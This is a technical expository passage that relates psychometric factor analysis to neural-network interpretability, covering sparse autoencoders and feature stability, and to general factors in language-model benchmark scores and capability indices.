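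In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from random directions. In a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. They measured this with kurtosis, the statistic behind varimax, but calculated it across the coordinates of a single activation vector instead of across people. If the model stored its features in random directions, the kurtosis should average 3. It was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

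To find the cause, they first made the model's normalisation step independent of the axes, but the extreme values remained. Rotating the weights of this modified model barely changed its performance, so the finished network did not depend on its preferred axes. Finally, they trained a model whose layers computed in one set of axes while the stream used another. It performed as well as the original, and the extreme values appeared only in the axes used for computing.

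This left Adam, the training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update of each weight separately, so it treats the axes used to store the weights differently from all other axes. Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional, but it gained support later, when small models trained without Adam had no preferred axes.

Rohe and Zeng could use high kurtosis to find the true factors because they assumed these were independent and heavy-tailed. In the residual stream, high kurtosis seems to reveal the axes the optimiser happened to use, so an analyst who rotated to maximise kurtosis could mistake an artefact of training for a true factor.

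### Observed activations and posited latents

A direction in a hidden layer is a weighted sum of recorded values. Like a principal component, it has an exact value for every input and therefore only one possible set of scores, so its ρ² and its Guttman index are both 1. If a direction separates true statements from false ones, researchers know exactly where each statement lies along it, though they may be wrong about what the direction measures.

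Factor indeterminacy arises again when a researcher posits an unobserved variable behind the activations. Someone might treat four directions as imperfect indicators of what a model "believes". If the directions correlated with that belief at .8, .6, .5 and .4, and the parts of them it didn't explain were uncorrelated, two variables that correlated only .48 with each other could fit the description of the belief equally well.

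Some networks include such variables by design. A variational autoencoder models each data point as generated by a few hidden variables, usually normally distributed. Its decoder turns hidden variables into data, and its encoder takes a data point and gives an approximate posterior distribution for the hidden variables. These networks often have posterior collapse, in which the approximate posterior is the same as the prior for every data point, so the encoder's output carries no information about the data.

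Peeters argues that posterior collapse is factor indeterminacy under another name. The common factor model is a linear version of this kind of network, and its posterior can be calculated exactly. For one factor, the posterior variance is 1 − ρ², so it approaches the prior variance of 1 as the tests become less informative:

| Loadings of the four tests | Posterior variance | ρ² | Guttman's index |
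|---|---|---|---|
| .8, .6, .5, .4 | .26 | .74 | .48 |
| All .3 | .72 | .28 | −.43 |
| All .1 | .96 | .04 | −.92 |
| All 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row the posterior has collapsed completely, and two versions of the factor can be exact opposites. No training method could prevent this, because the calculation is already exact. Other researchers have blamed collapse on the approximations used in training, poor local optima, or decoders so flexible that they can model the data without the hidden variables. Peeters concludes that collapse is a pervasive property of deep generative models rather than a result of how people train them.

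The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Weak indicators are sufficient for collapse but not necessary. If an encoder trained on the four tests in the first row gave everyone a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it would have collapsed even though the tests predict 74% of the factor's variance. The cause would then be the training or the decoder. Simulated data with a known ρ² could distinguish this kind of collapse from collapse caused by weak indicators.

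### How indeterminacy grows across layers

Peeters also argues that indeterminacy builds up when generative layers are stacked. Each layer's variables serve as the indicators for the layer above, but these indicators become fewer at each step and are known only imperfectly. Peeters writes that, except in degenerate cases, one is bound to reach a layer that collapses.

The linear case is easy to work out. Suppose 64 tests measure 16 factors, four tests to each. The 16 factors are indicators of four higher factors, and those four of a single factor at the top. If every loading is λ and the layer below has determinacy ρ², each lower factor acts like a test with a loading of λρ:

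| Layer | ρ² with loadings of .7 | ρ² with loadings of .4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 factors | .79 | .43 |
| 4 factors | .72 | .23 |
| 1 factor | .68 | .13 |

Determinacy falls at every step, as Peeters says, but with loadings of .7 the top factor's determinacy is still far from zero. In a larger hierarchy of the same kind, ρ² would level off at about .65 however many layers there were, and it would approach zero only if the loadings were .5 or less. Such a collapse is therefore a serious risk in deep hierarchies with low loadings, but it is not inevitable even in the linear model.

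Peeters presents a thought experiment and states, without proof, that the result carries over to nonlinear layers. Part of it does, because if each layer depends only on the one above, the data cannot contain more information about a higher layer than about the layer below it. But how quickly the information decreases at higher layers depends on the functions and the amount of noise, and a nearly noise-free layer would lose almost none.

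The argument does not apply to the hidden layers of an ordinary language model, because the model computes them from its input. They are formative, in the sense used earlier for socioeconomic status. Peeters recommends such layers as a remedy for indeterminacy. In that design, a very large number of observed variables makes a single generative layer determinate, and all higher layers are calculated from it.

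### Sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that there is little reason to expect features in the residual stream to line up with coordinates. Researchers therefore look for other directions, mainly using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks trained on the activations of a larger one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

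An SAE takes an activation vector h and computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

The entries of z are called latents, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most of them to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one latent. Training minimizes the difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ while limiting how many latents are active, either by penalizing active latents or by keeping only the k largest, as in a TopK SAE.

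In factor-analytic terms, W₂ contains the loadings and z the factor scores. Factor analysis uses fewer factors than tests, but an SAE might use 16,384 latents for activations with 768 coordinates. Even known directions would not then determine the scores without a further assumption. For example, three directions in a plane might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (.71, .71). The point (1, 1) can be written as the sum of the first two, as 1.41 times the third, or as any of infinitely many combinations of all three. If only one latent may be active, the diagonal is the only solution. If two may be active, the sum of the first two is also a solution.

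*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a general form of this condition, called the spark condition. It requires that two different sets of scores, each with at most k active latents, never give the same activation. If two SAEs both meet this condition and both reproduce a rich enough set of activations exactly with k active latents, their directions must be the same, apart from order and scale.

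The theorem is less reassuring in practice. It assumes perfect reconstruction, but real SAEs leave some variance unexplained. It also assumes a "rich enough" set of activations, whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³ activations. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem does not prove it.

### Comparison with simple structure

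Simple structure also relies on zeros, but in the loadings, whereas an SAE's zeros are in the scores. Each input activates few latents, while a latent's direction normally involves many coordinates. With 64 of 16,384 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on 0.4% of inputs. SAE latents are therefore much closer to Rohe and Zeng's mostly-zero factors.

Like rotation to simple structure, an SAE gives an answer whether or not its assumption is true. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an SAE can return a reconstruction even when the features violate its assumptions, and that extra latents provide candidate directions but don't show that these are the model's own features.

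Sparsity can also favour the wrong features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. But an SAE with nine latents can use one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The second solution is sparser, although the network represents colour and shape separately.

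### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs learn the same features when only their random starting weights differ. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same eight billion tokens of text in the same order. They then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, making the paired directions as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least .7 in each.

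Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. On Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30% of them. The overlap was smaller when SAEs had more latents or more active latents, and larger when they were trained longer.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test scored this description .87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

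*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its SAEs were robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the type and size of the SAEs. The earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with a penalty, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds with that type.

Seed dependence differs somewhat from rotational indeterminacy. Rotated solutions fit equally well, whereas Paulo and Belrose attribute their result to local optima, which may differ in quality. There could therefore be a single best SAE that training rarely reaches. Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that a solution is correct, just as agreement between random starts didn't in Browne's trials with the box problem.

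Song and colleagues replied that consistency is attainable and that researchers should prioritize it. They created artificial eight-dimensional data with 16 true features, three of which were active at a time. The directions found by a TopK SAE had an average similarity of .97 to the true ones, compared with .63 for a standard SAE. When TopK SAEs were trained on real language-model activations, the directions found from different random seeds had an average similarity of about .80.

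That figure conflicts less with the 42% than it appears to. If 60% of latents had partners with a similarity of .95 and the other 40% had partners with a similarity of .58, the average would be .80, but that 40% would still fall below the threshold of .7. The artificial test also suits TopK unusually well, because every data point had exactly as many active features as the SAE allowed.

### Different sizes

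Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they contained information it had missed. Others made it worse until the researchers removed the similar latents already there. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

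Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions of a large one. The second SAE described each of the 49,152 directions with about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and others. A language model given only descriptions of the meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

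This resembles a second-order factor analysis, but it breaks down the directions instead of the correlations between scores. The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully account for many of the latents. Still, the analyst's choice of size affects which features appear, much as the choice of rotation does in factor analysis. Leask and colleagues advise choosing whichever size suits the task.

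### Unstable features and shared subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on a layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. About 52% were stable, meaning that they turned up in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, turning up in at most 5%. Training on ten times as much text brought the unstable share down only to about 8%. Other types of SAE gave different results:

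| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | .3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 3% | 62% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 5% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 10% | 52% |

Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that the latents are unstable because of rotation, with each run finding the same region of the activation space but different axes within it. To show that this can happen, they built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the spark condition, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so uniqueness fails as soon as two of them can be active together.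 Usha Bhalla and others made a similar argument in 2026 about concepts that need several dimensions, for which many sets of axes are equally valid.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but still roughly 60% of the 768, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The dimensions found in one run described the unstable latents of other runs well, but two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a great deal. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

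In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) expected latents in crowded regions, whose directions lie close to many others, to be the least stable, because crowding should leave room for rotation. In SAEs trained on Pythia 70M, these latents were the most stable, which at first seems inconsistent with the rotation account. On Gerasimov's account, this might be because a crowded region always contains some direction similar enough to count as a match. Lim and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing when matched latents were active. Their activations had a median correlation of .90, against .03 or less for the second-best match, so the matches were not just an artifact of crowding.

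This rules out false matches as the explanation for most stable latents. The test excluded unstable latents, so it provides little evidence about whether they are rotations of each other.

Lim and colleagues also found that stability depended heavily on the number of active latents. It was 64% with 64 active, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256, although most latents in the last case were hardly ever active. The activations have 512 coordinates, so the spark condition can hold for at most 256 active latents. The last setting is at this limit, which may partly explain the drop.

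The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that often fewer than half of features reappear when the seed changes, and recommends reporting stability together with reconstruction error. Gerasimov and colleagues give another reason to report stability. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but almost none of the latents were stable.

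### Changing a hidden variable

The most important difference between the two fields is that researchers can set any hidden value in a neural network to whatever they like, run the same input again and see what changes, while psychologists cannot directly raise a person's g by half a standard deviation.

Gerasimov and colleagues used this to compare stable and unstable latents. They removed some latents from the SAE's reconstruction, replaced GPT-2's original activations with the result, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing stable latents worsened the predictions far more, even though they removed four times as many unstable ones. Each unstable latent is active less often, but the larger group should still have been active about 1.6 times as often in total. The stable latents therefore carry more of what the model uses, although part of the difference may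 come from their stronger activations.

Such experiments can separate a direction that the network uses from one that only correlates with its behaviour. If removing a direction changes nothing, it is at most a summary of other variables. The same method could separate a single cause from many small ones. If a direction predicts performance on many tasks because it adds up hundreds of units that each affect a few tasks, researchers can find this out by changing the units one at a time. Spearman and Thomson could not manipulate Thomson's bonds in this way.

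Intervening on hidden values does not determine which axes to use. In the two-unit network at the start of this section, raising either hidden value by 1 raises the output by 1. In the rotated network, raising one hidden value by 1 raises the output by 1.41, and raising the other has no effect. Both descriptions are correct, and each predicts the result of every experiment on the other. Researchers might reasonably prefer directions with separate effects, so that one changes only answers about law and another only arithmetic, but this is the simple structure criterion applied to effects instead of loadings.

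Interventions also don't settle how finely to divide the features. Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions from SAEs of different sizes. The smallest SAE preserved 91.5% of the predictive performance that the model loses when those activations are set to zero, and the largest, with 128 times as many latents, preserved 98.0%. The larger SAE did better, but both did well enough that this test gives little reason to call either list of features the network's own.

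Changing a latent variable in a variational autoencoder shows how the decoder's output depends on it. To learn whether the latent corresponds to a real cause of the data, a researcher would have to change something in the world.

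## General factors in the test scores of language models

Researchers also apply factor analysis to language models' test scores, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, such as school mathematics problems or programming exercises, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, a general factor may account for the correlations. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive, because the method needs only a table of scores.

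### Three early analyses

Three early analyses came from Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*:

| | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Kept | Variance explained |
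|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, oblimin rotation | 3 factors | 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor model with some loadings fixed at zero, no rotation | General factor and one narrower factor | 66% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components, no rotation | 3 components | 97%, of which 80% by the first |

Burnell and colleagues named their three factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Their factor model fitted poorly, which they attributed to the small sample. A Bayesian analysis of the same data also gave three factors, with similar loadings.

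Ilić and Gignac planned a model with four abilities and a general factor above them, but it gave negative unique variances for two of the abilities. A one-factor model fitted poorly, and a two-factor model had a loading of 1.07. They settled on a model with a general factor for all twelve tests, a narrower factor for reading and knowledge, and correlated residuals for three pairs of tests. This model fitted well, but they chose it after seeing the others fail on the same data.

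### Whether the factors depend on the rotation

Rotation cannot change the number of factors, because the analyst chooses that number before rotating. The choice depends on the selection rule and the battery of tests. Burnell and colleagues used a rule that balances fit against simplicity, and it suggested three factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data. For 156 models and ten benchmarks, it suggested one factor, which explains 75% of the variance.

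The names given to the factors depend on the rotation. Burnell and colleagues conclude that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic", and report that varimax gives nearly the same factors as oblimin. But both methods seek simple structure, so neither would have shown a general factor with equal loadings. The 27 tasks correlate .56 on average, so the first principal component must account for at least (1 + 26 × .56)/27 = 58% of the variance. An analyst who left the solution unrotated could have reported a strong general dimension from the same data.

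A second-order factor does not settle the matter here. The three factors correlate .43 (comprehension and language modelling), .51 (comprehension and reasoning) and .22 (language modelling and reasoning). The squared loading of comprehension on a general factor would be .43 × .51/.22 = .997, so the general factor would be almost identical to comprehension. If the correlation between language modelling and reasoning were .21, the squared loading would exceed 1 (a Heywood case). The 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from −.14 to .53. The name "comprehension" is also imprecise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists the tasks that load on this factor, and Burnell and colleagues had classified these tasks under four different abilities, including domain knowledge and deductive reasoning.

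Ruan and colleagues call their components general capability, reasoning and programming. They use weighted sums of the three to predict how models will do on other tasks. Rotating the components and adjusting the weights to match would give exactly the same predictions, but the names depend on which rotation is used.

The strength of the general factor also depends on which tests are in the battery. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The overall score correlated .86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but scores on a picture-based test of matrix reasoning correlated only .09 with it. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a battery with many visual tests might well have a weaker general factor.

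### How well benchmarks determine the factors

Haznitrama and colleagues report loadings from .768 to .943. Summing λ²/(1 − λ²) over the ten benchmarks gives S = 36.8, so ρ² = 36.8/37.8 = .97. Burnell and colleagues also report the loadings needed for this calculation. Ilić and Gignac found that the general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in a simple total of the tests. The best weighted sum correlates at least as strongly with the factor as the simple total does, so ρ² is at least .94.

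| Analysis | Factor | ρ² | Guttman's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Comprehension | .98 | .97 |
| | Language modelling | .98 | .96 |
| | Reasoning | .99 | .98 |
| Ilić and Gignac | General | at least .94 | at least .88 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | General | .97 | .95 |

These factors are much better determined than the one in the four-test example, where the index was .48. One reason is that benchmarks are very reliable. Ilić and Gignac report a median reliability of .97, compared with .88 for the subtests of a leading human intelligence test. Even so, with an index of .95, about 10% of models could be above average on one version of the factor and below average on another, if both versions are normally distributed.

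The figures for Burnell and colleagues are less trustworthy because they are based on loadings estimated from only 29 models. Grice's formula would be useless here because the inflation factor given earlier, (n − 1)/(n − p − 2), has a denominator of zero with 29 models and 27 tasks. The components of Ruan and colleagues have no indeterminacy because they are weighted sums of the scores.

So factor score indeterminacy is a minor problem for large sets of benchmarks, although high determinacy does not make the factor a single cause.

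### Related models and the effect of time

Factor analysts normally treat the people in a sample as independent, but language models are not independent, because developers build many of them by adjusting or merging existing ones. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Looser filters, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. But even the 591 may include many descendants of the same few models.

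Ruan and colleagues studied 77 models from 21 families. If models within a family were near-copies, the effective sample size would be about 21 rather than 77, which would raise the standard error of a correlation near zero from .11 to about .22.

Newer models also tend to be better at everything. Suppose two benchmarks are unrelated among models released in the same year, but the average on each rises by two standard deviations from one year to the next. Pooling equal numbers of models from both years gives a correlation of .50. Krakauer makes this point in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and adds that models share much of their training data and that developers optimise for known benchmarks.

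Krakauer found that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. To see how this changed over time, Krakauer also analysed four benchmarks within separate periods:

| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
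| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor began to split when developers introduced models specialised in reasoning, but acknowledges that the last sample is too small to confirm this. It is too small to show much, because even four unrelated benchmarks, tested on only four models, would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average.

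### Capability on a single scale

Developers stop using benchmarks once most models score near 100%, so old and new models rarely take the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the predicted scores are 23% and 88%.

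The scale's unit and zero point are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying or shifting all capabilities and difficulties together leaves the predictions unchanged if the slopes are adjusted to match. Ho and colleagues fix both by choosing one benchmark as the reference. The model has no rotational indeterminacy, but only because it assumes a single dimension.

That assumption works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the model explains 71% of the variance on average. The errors have a pattern, though, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues cite a principal component analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who named the second component "Claudiness".

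The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version limited to software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. The choice of benchmarks can therefore determine which of two leading models ranks higher. Ho and colleagues note that even splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight.

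### Size and training compute as common causes

Psychologists have no agreed candidate for the common cause behind g. Language models have two obvious and measurable candidates: size, which is the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the network, and training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Ruan and colleagues estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of text (tokens) used in training.

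In the data of Burnell and colleagues, the logarithm of model size correlates .70 with comprehension, .49 with language modelling and .51 with reasoning. If size were the only reason the three factors correlate, the correlations would be the products of these numbers:

| Pair of factors | Observed correlation | Due to size | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and language modelling | .43 | .34 | .09 |
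| Comprehension and reasoning | .51 | .36 | .15 |
| Language modelling and reasoning | .22 | .25 | −.03 |

Model size could account for most of what the factors have in common, whereas brain size explained little in the comparable calculation for people. But the sample is small, and Ilić and Gignac found a weaker relationship. Across 577 models, the number of parameters correlated .54 with the general factor. If size affected the tests only through that factor, holding size constant would still leave a covariance of .46 between two tests with the average loading of .81, down from .66. Half of their models had 7.2 billion parameters or fewer, so much of the variation between them must come from something else, such as the training data.

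Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, where developers use the same methods at different scales, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above .9). The other two components generally do too. The models in a family therefore lie close to a single line in the space of the three components, and more than one dimension is needed in large part because families differ from each other.

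Compute cannot be the only common cause, because developers learn to use it more efficiently. From three families of Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimate that multiplying compute by ten raises capability by about .39 units. Better methods add about .30 units a year at constant compute, so the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Depending on the family, the estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

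Developers can also vary compute by training the same kind of model at several scales, so the evidence that compute raises scores is better than any evidence psychologists have that g does. But compute, much like years of schooling, could raise scores by improving one general ability or, as in Thomson's theory, thousands of separate skills at once.

Instruction tuning, which is further training in following instructions, affects some abilities differently from others. Burnell and colleagues found that it correlates .44 with reasoning but −.50 with language modelling, a pattern that a single general ability could not produce. The smallest tuned version of GPT-3 scored 3.5 standard deviations lower on language modelling than its untuned counterpart, and about the same on reasoning.

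### Two models with nearly the same index

Epoch AI also grades models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and human employees would have to meet all of them (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested their successors in November. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the capabilities index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

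A gap like this can occur even when the general factor is strong. Suppose the average on the work tasks has a loading of .9 and a standard deviation of 15 points across models. The difference in this average between two models with the same factor score then has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × .19) = 9.2 points. If the scores are normally distributed, about 7% of such pairs would differ by 17 points or more. With a loading of .77, about 21% would. People are also more likely to notice a pair with a large gap than the many pairs without one.

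Factor score indeterminacy explains little of the gap. If the index determined capability as well as the ten benchmarks of Haznitrama and colleagues do, its uncertainty would add a difference with a standard deviation of only about 3 points. The gap is more likely to come from abilities that the index misses or gives little weight, or from chance in a small set of tasks. The October round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

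*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models on another benchmark, using 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though it did badly at software engineering. If Fable were stronger on a second broad factor for practical work, it should have led there too. Narrower strengths, which help on some kinds of work and not others, fit the results from both benchmarks better.

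The comparison therefore shows that the index is not enough to predict how a model will do on a particular set of tasks. The comparison cannot show whether those tasks share the benchmarks' general factor, because that requires correlations across many models. Hong tested six, and a correlation near zero across six models has a standard error of about .45.
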